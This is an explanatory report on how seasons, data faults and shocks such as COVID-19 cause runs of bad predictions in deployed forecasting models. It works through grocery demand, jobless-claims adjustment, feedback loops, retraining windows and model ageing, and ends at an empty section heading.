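# Seasons, data faults and shocks such as COVID-19 as causes of runs of bad predictions in deployed AI

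## Deployed prediction models and the ways their data change

A prediction model is a computer program that uses recorded data to estimate an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's sales or a patient's chance of needing a hospital bed. Engineers train it on past cases with known outcomes. The model is deployed once people or other software act on its predictions in real operations. Its usefulness then depends on new data resembling the training data. Seasons, faults in the data supply and rare shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic can all make the new data differ. Because a deployed model makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, one such change can spoil many predictions before anyone notices.

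### From the till to the order

A supermarket wants to predict how many punnets of strawberries each store will sell tomorrow, so that it can put the right number on the morning truck. Dharmawardane, Sillanpää and Holmström (2021), in *High-frequency forecasting for grocery point-of-sales*, worked on this problem with a Nordic company that supplies planning software to retailers. They cite an estimate that Walmart, with about 5,000 US stores and as many as 200,000 products in each, would need almost a billion separate forecasts, which is too many to check by hand.

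The data start as sales records from the tills. A data pipeline, the chain of systems that collects, transforms and delivers data to a model, adds these records up by product, store and day, and joins them to the price list, promotion plan, weather and calendar. It produces a row of features for each product in each store. A feature is an input variable that the model uses to make a prediction, such as units sold on the same weekday last week or tomorrow's discount. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, a dataset from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) set up a seven-day forecast from past demand, promotions, weather and holidays. They treat the coming week's weather as known, which in practice means relying on an outside weather forecast.

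Training fits a rule that links the features to the sales that followed, and it usually happens more than once. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes production pipelines that make predictions continuously and refit their models periodically on the latest data. The retraining window is the span of recent data used in a refit.

Each evening the model forecasts demand, and ordering software turns the forecasts into order quantities. If the forecast is 100 punnets and the store has 20 left, the order might be 80 plus a margin for a busy day. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) treats ordering as choosing the quantity with the lowest expected cost, which requires a full probability distribution of demand, not just a best guess. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) feeds its forecast into a simulated stocking policy. *Flowr* (2026), a design for large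 supermarket chains, passes forecasts directly to the software agents that monitor stock and place orders.

After closing time, the till records provide the label, which is the true outcome the retailer can check the prediction against. The time between the prediction and its label is the label delay. It is a day for a forecast of tomorrow and a week for the last day of a seven-day forecast. The retailer can't measure the error until the label arrives, but the model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

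The label can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. and records 100 sales, though customers wanted 200. A forecast of 200 would have been right, but it would count as a miss by 100 when compared with recorded sales. Those records are then used in further training. An introductory chapter from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes this whole process as a loop. It warns that machine learning pipelines can fail silently, because the software keeps running when data go missing or change their distribution, and only the output gets worse.

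### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Write x for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is given the input. If it rains on 30% of days and the store sells out of soup on 20% of rainy days, then it rains and the soup sells out on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of days. Distribution shift is any statistical difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

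Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, P(y|x). Suppose it normally rains on 30% of days and a store sells out of soup on 20% of rainy days. In a wet autumn, it rains on 60% of days and the store still sells out on 20% of the rainy ones, so the share of days with both rain and a sellout rises from 6% to 12%. Concept drift changes P(y|x). For example, after a rival shop across the road closes, it still rains on 30% of days, but the soup runs out on half of the rainy ones.

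Concept drift hurts a model because the relation it was fitted to has changed. Covariate shift would not hurt a model that had the relation exactly right, but real models tend to have it right only where they had plenty of training cases. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* that the new inputs may fall mostly in a region where the model performs poorly. For example, a forecasting model with only three days above 35 °C in its training data has little data on which to base its predictions in a heat wave.

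Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on which features the model uses. Sales of turkey jump before Christmas. If the date is a feature, the input is unusual but its relationship to sales hasn't changed. If the date is not a feature, a Tuesday at the same price now goes with ten times the sales, which is concept drift for that model. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) similarly traces drift to hidden variables that nobody can measure directly.

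Terminology varies across the literature. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), as does *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists several names for a change in P(y|x), including "real concept drift", "concept shift" and "conditional shift". *Shift Happens* (2021) also lists prior probability shift, a change in how common each outcome is while the typical inputs for each outcome stay the same. Webb and colleagues observe that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does, so the two factors above are enough to cover changes in P(y). From here on, this report uses "concept drift" in the narrow sense of a change in P(y|x), because that meaning helps in tracing causes.

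### Seasons, faults and shocks

Seasonality is a pattern that repeats with the calendar, such as every week or year. A data-quality change is a change in how staff or systems record, code, delay or lose data, whether or not the world has also changed. A shock is a sudden event with no close precedent in the training data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists similar causes for hospital data, including seasonal variation, new clinical protocols and recording errors.

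It would be convenient if each source changed its own part of the formula. None does, as a few grocery examples make clear:

| Source | Changes P(x) | Changes P(y given x) | Changes only the recording of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonality | Hot days become common in July | With no date feature, the same price and weekday go with more turkey sales in December | The clocks go back, and two different hours of sales carry the same time stamp |
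| Data-quality change | A wrong entry in the price file reaches the tills, and shoppers really pay the wrong price | The tills start to subtract returns from sales, so the label has a new meaning | The weather feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit |
| Shock | A lockdown moves much of the trade to home delivery | Shoppers stockpile, and an ordinary Tuesday goes with triple the pasta sales | Staff fall ill, stock counts arrive late, and the model runs on old ones |

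The last column causes the most confusion. When the weather feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a mild day of 20 degrees arrives as 68, and the model forecasts sales for impossible heat. The shoppers haven't changed, but an analyst with only the recorded data would find a new distribution of temperatures and a new relation between temperature and sales, just as if the climate and the customers had both changed.

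Seasonal changes seem easier to predict than other changes because they recur. Webb and colleagues call the yearly round of weather cyclical drift, in which the same distributions return in the same order. They consider a cycle inherently predictable when something in it is constant, such as its length or starting date, because an algorithm can infer that constant. A stock market crash has no such constant, and its onset, duration and size are all hard to foresee. Recurrent drift can fall between these two cases. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies holiday spending as "recurrent" drift, while the 2010 overview *Learning under Concept Drift* distinguishes recurrence from seasonality because an old pattern may return on no fixed timetable.

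An algorithm can learn a seasonal pattern only from data that contain it. The FreshRetailNet records run from March to June 2024. They include the Qingming, Labour Day and Dragon Boat holidays but no winter, so for a model trained only on these records, the first cold January would be as new as an epidemic. A full year of data is better but still limited, because it includes only one December. If a supplier went on strike that month, a model could not separate the effects of the strike from those of Christmas using that year's data alone.

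The model must also be able to represent the seasonal pattern. Dharmawardane and colleagues expect daily grocery sales to have at least two cycles, one weekly and one annual, but two of the most popular forecasting methods in their original form allow for only one. Their partner company modelled the annual cycle and used predefined rules and a good deal of manual work for the weekly pattern. A year also has about 52.18 weeks, so a model that assumes 52 drifts from the calendar by a day or so every year.

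A shock can affect every column of the table at once. Duckworth and colleagues describe how COVID-19 affected the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital. Fewer patients walked in, which changed the mix of inputs. The department altered its procedures, which can change the outcome for similar patients. The share of patients with recorded vital signs also changed. A supermarket in the same weeks could have had new delivery customers, stockpiling and empty shelves that capped its recorded sales, during the run-up to Easter, when demand shifts anyway.

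### Cascades

A cascade is a run of bad predictions that one change sets off over time through retraining or dependent systems. In the strawberry example, the store sells out at 11, the record shows 100 instead of 200, the next refit lowers the forecast, the next order is smaller, and the store sells out again. Wang and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle, and *Censored Data Forecasting* describes "spiral-down effects". If the warehouse plans its purchases from the same forecasts, it also buys too little.

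*Moving Fast With Broken Data* explains that a routine check may miss the bad refit because engineers test the new model on data they held back from training, and those data probably contain the same corruption. Errors at a hundred stores form a cascade only if they have a common origin, however large the total. How long the errors last and how far they spread depends on the features, the retraining schedule and the links between systems.

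### Measuring how bad the predictions are

Suppose the model also predicts whether a store will sell out before closing. Here are four stores, with the predictions that the model made and those it would have made after a fault that halves every probability:

| Store | Predicted chance | Chance after the fault | Sold out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
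| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the model ranks four stores A, B, C, D from most to least likely to sell out, and only A and C sell out. There are four pairs of a store that sold out and a store that did not. The model orders three of them correctly but wrongly puts C below B, so its AUROC is 0.75.

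Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The original predictions average 0.5 and half the stores sold out. This is a good sign, but four stores are far too few to establish calibration. A proper check would gather hundreds of predictions near 0.8 and see whether about 80% of them came true.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Before the fault it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.20. Afterwards it is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. The average prediction has dropped to 0.25, while half the stores still sell out. The AUROC is still 0.75 because halving every prediction doesn't change their order, so a retailer that tracked only AUROC would miss the fault.

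The Brier score can improve from one season to the next simply because sell-outs have become rare. A forecaster who always gives the true overall frequency p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the stores sell out and 0.09 when a tenth do.

Forecasts of quantities need other measures. Wang and colleagues use the weighted absolute percentage error, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total demand, and a signed version in which errors in opposite directions cancel. If demand is 100 on two days and the forecasts are 80 and 120, the absolute error is 20% and the signed error is zero, because the forecasts are inaccurate but not too high or too low on average.

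### What each kind of evidence can establish about cause

In an experiment, researchers change the data themselves. Webb and colleagues generated 100 artificial data streams of 300,000 cases each and, after case 100,000, altered P(y|x) by a chosen amount while keeping P(x) fixed. If accuracy drops at that point in stream after stream, the change in P(y|x) is almost certainly the cause. Artificial streams cannot show how often such changes happen in a shop or a hospital, or how large they are.

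Observing a deployed model, by contrast, shows a real change at its real size, but many things usually changed in the same weeks. A backtest, which replays past data in time order to see how a model would have done, shares this problem. It also leaves out the effect of predictions on later data, because nobody acted on its predictions. Duckworth and colleagues ran a backtest on their emergency department records and found it difficult to tell whether the inputs had moved into regions where the model was weak or the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* attributes hospitals' decisions to switch off sepsis alerts during the pandemic to changing patient demographics, but the same caution applies to that explanation.

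Company reports can give strong evidence of what caused a single incident, because engineers with access to the logs can trace a bad forecast to, for example, a field that went blank one night, restore the field and check that the forecast recovers. But outsiders can seldom repeat the check, and companies choose which incidents to publish, so these reports are a poor guide to how common each fault is. Surveys cover many more organisations and can show how many practitioners say they have met a given problem. However, each answer is the respondent's own diagnosis, often from memory, and a team that never found out why its forecasts went wrong may well attribute the errors to the pandemic.

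## Theory: how one change produces a run of errors

When the data change, a deployed model keeps applying the rule that fitted its old data. The size of the first error depends on how similar the new data are to the old. How long the errors continue depends on whether the unusual data also enter later inputs, the next refit or other systems that use the forecast.

### The first error

Covariate shift looks like the easiest change to handle, because only the mix of inputs moves. Statisticians have a standard correction for it, which gives each old case an importance weight:

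w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old(x) is how often input x occurred in the training data and p_new(x) is how often it occurs now. An input that has become twice as common counts twice as much.

At the store that sells soup, rain goes from 30% of days to 60%, so a rainy day gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and a dry day gets 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the forecast misses by 10 tubs on an average rainy day and by 4 on an average dry one, the average miss over the old records is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 tubs. With the weights it is 0.3 × 2 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.57 × 4 = 7.6 tubs, which is the average miss the store will see in the wet autumn. Engineers can also train the model with these weights, which makes errors count more on the kind of day that has become more common. This helps mainly when the model is too simple to fit all kinds of days well.

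Suppose it now snows in a town with no snowy days in its records. The new mix of days is 50% rainy, 40% dry and 10% snowy. The weight for a snowy day is 0.1/0, which is undefined, but the software shows no error because it computes weights only for days in the records. The average miss estimated from the reweighted records is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6 tubs. If the forecast is off by 50 tubs on snowy days, the real average is 6.6 + 0.1 × 50 = 11.6 tubs.

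Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that whenever some new cases fall outside the range of the old data, the reweighted loss is lower than the true loss for every model. The difference is the loss on those new cases. Reweighting can't account for it because there are no old cases in that range to give more weight.

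How much this matters depends partly on luck. Fang and colleagues show this with an example in which points fall in four squares, two on the left and two on the right. All 200 training points come from the left, where the upper square is red and the lower one blue. If each square on the right has the same colour as the one beside it, a classifier trained with importance weights does very well on all four. If the colours on the right are swapped, the same method gets only half the points right, no better than guessing and worse than a classifier trained on four labelled points, one from each square. The training data and the correct weights are identical in both versions, so an engineer with only the old data could not tell which one applied. A supermarket in March 2020 was in this position because its records contained no lockdown days.

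Having a few relevant cases helps less than one might hope. Suppose 3 of 1,000 recorded days were hotter than 35 °C, and next summer 30% of days will be. Weighting the records to match next summer gives each of the three hot days a weight of 0.3/0.003 = 100. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 33, so the 1,000 days provide about as much information as 33 equally weighted days, and the forecast for hot weather is still based on only three days.

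The problem compounds for sequences, which *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys across several sciences. If the steps of a sequence are independent and alike, the average squared weight of the whole sequence is the average for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. In the rain example the daily figure is 0.3 × 2² + 0.7 × 0.57², or about 1.43, and over seven days it grows to about 12. If a retailer reweighted two years of past weeks to judge its seven-day forecasts, its estimate from those 104 weeks would be about as precise as one from nine unweighted weeks. Real weather isn't independent from one day to the next, so the figure would differ.

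*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise in which the statistician raises each weight to a power. A power of one half reduces the weight of a hot day from 100 to 10 and raises the effective sample size from 33 to about 750. But the hot days then carry only 3.5% of the total weight, although they will make up 30% of the summer, so most of the correction is lost. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory also assumes that the weights have an upper limit or that the statistician knows them exactly. These assumptions are hard to justify early in a shock, because there is still little data from the new distribution.

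### Seasonal factors after a jump in level

A forecast can also fail because of how it combines the season with everything else. Suppose a shop sells 250 units in a December week and would have sold 200 without the seasonal effect. The forecaster can write the December effect as a factor of 1.25 or as a fixed addition of 50. As long as the non-seasonal level stays near 200, both methods give almost the same forecast, and the forecaster can't tell from past sales which is right.

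Then a shock lifts the non-seasonal level to 1,200. The factor gives a forecast of 1,500 and the fixed addition gives 1,250. The 250-unit gap comes from choosing between two methods that gave the same forecast the year before. The better method depends on why December was busy. The fixed addition is right if the extra 50 units always went to one office for its Christmas party, while the factor is right if every customer buys a quarter more in December.

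US government statisticians faced this choice in 2020 with initial jobless claims, the applications people file for unemployment benefit after losing a job. To show the trend, the statisticians remove the usual seasonal movement by dividing by a factor or subtracting an amount, the reverse of the forecaster's calculation. Claims are normally low in late August, so the adjustment raises them. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) gives 176,867 actual claims for one such week in 2019 and 215,000 after adjustment, an increase of about 38,000. For the week ending August 22, 2020, it gives 821,591 actual claims and 1,006,000 after adjustment. The statisticians divided by a factor of about 0.82 in both years, but the increase grew to about 184,000. There is no obvious reason why the pandemic would have made the August lull nearly five times as deep.

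In the same release, the Department announced that it would switch to additive adjustment the following week, because multiplicative factors can systematically over- or under-adjust after a large shift in level. Patrick Carey, a division chief at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies the factors, said in MNI's *US Job Data Gap May Shrink on Claims Adjustment* that the change would bring claims closer to other labour statistics, including the unemployment rate. Those statistics had used similar methods since March.

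The switch then created a false signal of its own. The Department of Labor reported that in the week ending August 29, actual claims rose by 7,591 while adjusted claims fell by 130,000, from 1,011,000 to 881,000. The adjusted figure fell so far because the Department had adjusted the new week by addition but had left the earlier weeks as they were, adjusted by the old method. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* used one method throughout and found an increase, to 883,000. The old method would probably have shown a small rise too, since dividing the new week's actual claims by the previous year's factor gives roughly 1,017,000. Any forecasting model that used adjusted claims as a feature would have taken in the false fall along with the real data.

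The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims* explains that statistical tests favour multiplicative adjustment of this series in normal times. The Bureau therefore uses additive adjustment only for the weeks from March 21, 2020 to June 19, 2021, and multiplicative adjustment before and after. Switching back required deciding when the shock was over, which is much easier to do afterwards.

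### Two odd weeks and five bad forecasts

An error can outlive its cause because today's data are tomorrow's inputs. Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly sales of pasta with this rule:

forecast = ½ × last week's sales + ½ × sales in the same week last year

Sales are normally 100 units a week. In week 0 shoppers stockpile and buy 300. In week 1 they eat from their cupboards and buy 40. From week 2 sales are 100 again.

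| Week | Last week's sales | Same week last year | Forecast | Actual sales | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 40 | +160 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 52 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| 53 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Two odd weeks caused five bad forecasts. Week 0 could not have been predicted from the sales records. In week 1 the model treats the stockpiling as a sign of strong demand, when it means that people have enough pasta. Sales in weeks 2, 52 and 53 are normal, and the forecasts for those weeks are wrong only because their inputs still include the odd weeks.

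The errors a year later are harder to anticipate and trace. Every forecast between weeks 3 and 51 is exactly right, so the retailer has good reason to think the problem is over. Then the store orders twice as much pasta as it needs, and an analyst who looks for the cause in that week's data will find nothing wrong.

In this example the two weights stayed at one half throughout, but retraining could have made the forecasts worse. Suppose the retailer forecasts from a single feature, last week's departure from 100, and refits its weight by least squares on records in which only weeks 0 and 1 are unusual. In those records, a departure of +200 is followed by −60, which is followed by 0. The fitted weight is (200 × −60) / (200² + 60²), or about −0.28. The rule now implies that a good week leads to a bad one, which is reasonable after stockpiling but a poor guide in almost every other case. If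 a promotion later raises sales by 100, the next forecast will be 28 below normal.

### How much history to keep

With a shorter retraining window, a model drops odd weeks from its training data sooner and adapts to a lasting change faster, but random variation affects its forecasts more.

Suppose average weekly sales move from 100 to 150 and stay there, and the sales of each week vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 20. The retailer's forecast is the mean of the last n weeks. Once k weeks at the new level are in the window, the expected forecast is

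100 + 50 × k/n

which reaches 150 when k equals n. A 12-week mean is only halfway there after six weeks and takes 12 to catch up. A 2-week mean takes two.

If the random variation is independent from week to week, the mean of n weeks has a standard error of 20/√n, which is 5.8 for the 12-week mean and 14.1 for the 2-week mean. So even in a year when nothing changes, the 2-week forecast typically differs from the true average by about 14 units, and the store's orders vary with the forecast.

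Squared errors put the two costs on one scale. While it catches up, the 12-week mean accumulates a squared error of about 11,300 from lagging behind, compared with about 3,100 for the 2-week mean. In return, it saves 200 − 33 = 167 every week from its lower noise. It takes about 49 weeks of those savings to pay for one slow catch-up. If shifts of this size come more often than that, the 2-week window does better overall, and if they are rarer, the 12-week window does. With one shift a year, a window in between beats both:

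| Window | Weeks to catch up | Standard error | Average squared error, one shift a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 | 14.1 | 260 |
| 5 weeks | 5 | 8.9 | 186 |
| 12 weeks | 12 | 5.8 | 250 |

These figures measure the error in estimating the average. The random variation of the coming week adds the same amount to every row.

The ranking changes for a brief shock. If a single week of 300 interrupts a run of 100s, it raises the 12-week mean by 17 units for 12 weeks and the 2-week mean by 100 units for two weeks. The errors add up to 200 units either way, but the 2-week window concentrates them in two weeks, so its total squared error is six times as high. A retailer therefore does better with a shorter window if the change will last and a longer one if it will pass, but in the first week of a shock nobody knows which it is. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, chose a shorter window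 during the pandemic. A window of a few weeks also has a problem every year, because in early December it contains no December data.

### Waiting for labels

This assumes that the retailer knows last week's sales when it makes the next forecast. If the figures arrive four weeks later, the 2-week mean takes six weeks to catch up and the 12-week mean takes 16. Adding the same delay to both removes much of the short window's relative advantage.

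Delay also lengthens the run of errors in the pasta example, because a rule that reacts late to a short shock can react after the shock has ended. Suppose the retailer has to use sales from two weeks ago instead of last week's. The forecast for week 1 is 100, which is too high by 60. The stockpiling then makes the week 2 forecast too high by 100, and the slump makes the week 3 forecast too low by 30. With week 0 and the two errors a year later, that makes six bad forecasts.

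A lender must wait longer than a grocer to measure its model's errors. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 loans a week with a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within a year. If a recession changes the relation between income and default, the bank must wait a full year for complete labels on the first week of loans approved after the change. By then it will have approved another 52,000 loans with the old model.

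The bank could retrain earlier on the labels it has, but they are a skewed sample. A borrower who defaults in month two gets a label in month two, while a borrower who repays gets one only at the end of the year. If the bank trains only on settled cases, nearly all its examples will be defaults. If it counts everyone who has not yet defaulted as a good borrower, it will underestimate the risk.

### From one model to others

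In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google draw on their experience of running live systems to describe how a change in one place causes problems elsewhere. The paper reports no experiments or incident counts, so it is good evidence that errors spread in these ways but weak evidence of how often they do.

The features in a model are entangled, so if the distribution of one changes, a refit can alter the weights on all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts strawberry sales from the temperature and from visits to the store's website, which both rise on sunny days. The visit counter breaks and returns zeros for a month, and the next refit moves all the weight to temperature. Forecasts still look fine on sunny days but fail on a cool bank holiday,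 when website visits would have revealed the demand. These failures continue after the counter is repaired, until another refit restores the weight on visits.

Repairs can cause errors too. A model trained on a faulty signal has usually learned to compensate for the fault, so Sculley and colleagues warn against silent corrections. Suppose the counter shows 1,200 visits when there were really 1,000, and 120 of the visitors buy strawberries. The model fits 0.1 sales per counted visit and correctly forecasts 120. When engineers fix the counter, it shows 1,000 and the forecast drops to 100, though customers still want 120. If the next refit uses equal numbers of weeks from before and after the repair, least squares gives about 0.108 sales per visit and a forecast of 108. The forecast recovers fully only when the last of the faulty weeks has left the training window.

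Sculley and colleagues also describe the risk of keeping features that a model could do without. In their example, a company changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers as features. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model still relies on them for some products, so its predictions for those products all go wrong at once.

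Errors can also spread when one model is built on another. In a correction cascade, a team that needs predictions for a slightly different problem trains a second model to correct the output of an existing one. Suppose the main model always forecasts 90 for city-centre stores that sell 100, and a second model learns to multiply that forecast by 1.11. When engineers improve the main model so that it correctly predicts 100, the corrected forecast becomes 111. If a third model for holidays depends on the second, its forecasts will be wrong too. Sculley and colleagues call the result an improvement deadlock, because improving any one part makes the whole system worse. Shocks spread in the same way. When stockpiling pushes the main forecast to 200 in week 1 of the pasta example, the second model raises it to 222, although the store will sell only 40.

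The team that built the correction knows about the dependency, but a model can also have undeclared consumers, which are systems that use its output without its maintainers' knowledge. A forecasting team might write its predictions to a shared table, and a colleague in another department might use them to plan staff shifts. In week 1 the store then has twice the usual number of shelf stackers when the shelves don't need restocking, and no one on the forecasting team knows to warn the scheduler. O'Reilly describes a related hazard during the launch of a new model, when older versions of the software read the output that the new one logs and the source of the trouble becomes hard to find. In 2025, a single faulty feature file spread across the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Researchers who interviewed practitioners call such chains of data problems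 "data cascades".

A fixed threshold can turn a modest error into a complete failure. Suppose the store sends an extra delivery whenever the predicted chance of a sell-out exceeds 0.5. A fault that halves every probability leaves none above 0.5, so the extra deliveries stop. Sculley and colleagues note that an ordinary refit can cause the same problem, because people often set thresholds by hand and the old value may not suit the new model.

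Systems with no data connection can still affect each other through the world. The paper's example is two stock-market models at different investment companies. A bug in one model changes its bids, which move the prices that the other model uses as inputs. Neither company can see the whole loop in its own logs.

### Sales that stop at the stock level

A model can also damage its own future training data, which Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop. The strawberry stock-outs are a clear case. In any week,

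recorded sales = the smaller of demand and stock

Suppose demand is 80 in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half, so the true average is 100. The store stocks exactly the forecast and periodically refits the forecast as the average of sales recorded since the last refit. It starts with the correct forecast of 100. It sells 80 in the weak weeks and runs out at 100 in the strong weeks, so recorded sales average 90. It then stocks 90, records 80 or 90, and refits to 85. The next forecast is 82.5, and later ones keep falling towards 80, even though demand has not changed.

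As this continues, the forecast appears to get more accurate because the store's data leaves out the customers who went home without strawberries. With a stock of 80, the store sells 80 every week, which exactly matches the forecast of 80.

A safety margin can prevent the decline. If the store stocks 20 more than the forecast, it starts with 120, meets all the demand, and records the true average of 100. If it stocks only 10 more, the forecast settles at 90. In practice demand has no clear maximum, so even with a generous margin the forecast will be somewhat too low.

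The margin helps less after a shock. Suppose demand jumps to 180 or 220, an average of 200, while the store still stocks 120. It sells out every week and records sales of 120, even though customers wanted more. The next forecast is therefore 120, so the store stocks 140, sells out again and forecasts 140. The store needs four refits to reach a forecast of 180, but with complete records of demand it would have reached 200 in one. Anyone reading the sales history would see steady growth instead of a sudden jump, and might look for reasons why strawberries were gradually becoming more popular.

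Sculley and colleagues suggest using some randomisation or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. The grocer could overstock a few randomly chosen stores each week and measure demand there, though some strawberries would rot.

### When the errors die out

Many errors go away without help. This happens most simply when the odd data leave the model's inputs and its retraining window before the next change. The pasta forecasts recover in week 54 because the rule looks back only one year. Even this recovery depends on how the store responds. If it orders 200 in week 52 and clears the surplus at a discount, it might sell 150 instead of 100. Those sales also enter the records, so the forecast for week 104 will be 125.

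When errors feed back in this way, whether they shrink or grow depends on r, the ratio of each error to the one before. If r is 0.5, an initial error of 100 is followed by errors of 50, 25 and so on. If r is 1, the error stays the same size, and if r is greater than 1, it grows. A loop through several systems can have a large r even when each team's contribution looks reasonable. Suppose a store's forecast is 100 units too high. The warehouse adds a safety margin and buys 150 too many. It discounts the surplus, and the store's recorded sales rise by 120. A forecast fitted to those sales is 120 too high, so r is 1.2, and the next error will be 144.

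A loop can converge on the wrong value, as the stock-out forecasts do when they settle smoothly at 80 while demand averages 100. Retraining removes an error only if the labels record the true outcome and arrive while the conditions they describe still hold. The new data must also cover the cases the model will be used on next, and the model must be able to represent the new relation. For example, refitting after the first snowfall helps only if the weather data distinguish snow from rain.

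People can also stop an error before it reaches the next system. Sculley and colleagues recommend action limits, which are broad bounds on what a system may do without human review. In the pasta example, limiting the forecast to 150 would cut the error from 160 to 110 in week 1 and from 100 to 50 in week 52. If demand had really settled at 300, the same limit would have left half the customers without pasta until someone raised the limit.

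## Experiments with later seasons, damaged inputs and unseen extremes

A researcher can measure the effect of a missing season by training one copy of a model on days from the whole year and another on the same number of days with none from winter, then testing both in January. A consistent gap between their results comes from the missing winter, because nothing else differs. Few experiments isolate a single cause this well, because most are backtests, in which several things change at once. Others damage the inputs of a trained model or test it on events more extreme than any in its training records.

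### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how a model's error changes when nobody retrains it. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waits at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four models on each dataset (a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network), for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs.

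For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picks a random date, trains the model on the year before it and tests the model on data from a random later date. The result is a ratio:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. In the second case, a typical miss of 10 minutes has grown to about 14.

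Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. This figure can't show what share of AI models get worse with time, though people often quote it that way. The paper gives no rule for how large or lasting a rise in error must be to count, so the 91% could include both a model whose error rose by a tenth and one whose error quadrupled. The pairs are also far from independent, because nearly half come from US airports, which share airlines, holidays and storms.

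Vela and colleagues kept only datasets with several years of complete records and no abrupt change in the outcome, and only models that started out accurate, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation. The 91% figure therefore describes gradual change in initially accurate models that nobody retrains. It excludes shocks and data faults, and it doesn't apply to a grocer who refits a model every week.

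The paper also argues that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Its main evidence is that on one dataset the neural network's error began to rise after about a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. This argument goes too far. A model that nobody retrains computes the same function every day, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. The comparison does show that the same drift can make one model inaccurate but not another, so an engineer can't tell from a plot of the data alone whether a particular model needs retraining.

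### Seasons that the outcome does not show

Some of the errors that Vela and colleagues measured rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and hospital waits, which showed no visible seasonal pattern and which the models predicted less than an hour ahead. The cause may be seasonal concept drift that leaves the average outcome unchanged. If snow delays flights in January and thunderstorms delay them in July, the average delay could be the same in both months, but a model that had learned only the effects of snow would predict July delays poorly.

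Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on the same weather data twice, once with a full year of history and once with three months. The three-month version's error was much more periodic and had higher peaks, as one would expect when the training data cover only part of the year. If a model is trained on winter data, the weather differs most from that data about six months later and resembles it again after twelve, so the model's error can be worse at six months than at a year. A test that stops after the first few months can therefore miss the worst of the problem, and a test exactly one year later can miss it altogether.

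In thermal images, a warm body stands out much more against a cold street in January than against hot asphalt in August. *Seasons in Drift* (2021) used thermal footage to test detectors at times of year other than the one they were trained on. *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (2024) uses an extended version of that dataset, with more than a million images from 188 days between May 2020 and April 2021, in which people have marked the pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. The later study spreads its training and test images evenly over the whole period, which suits its aim of making a model forget selected patterns. But a detector trained this way has learned from every season, so its test score is weak evidence of how well a detector trained on winter images would work if left running until August.

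### Longer gaps between training and use

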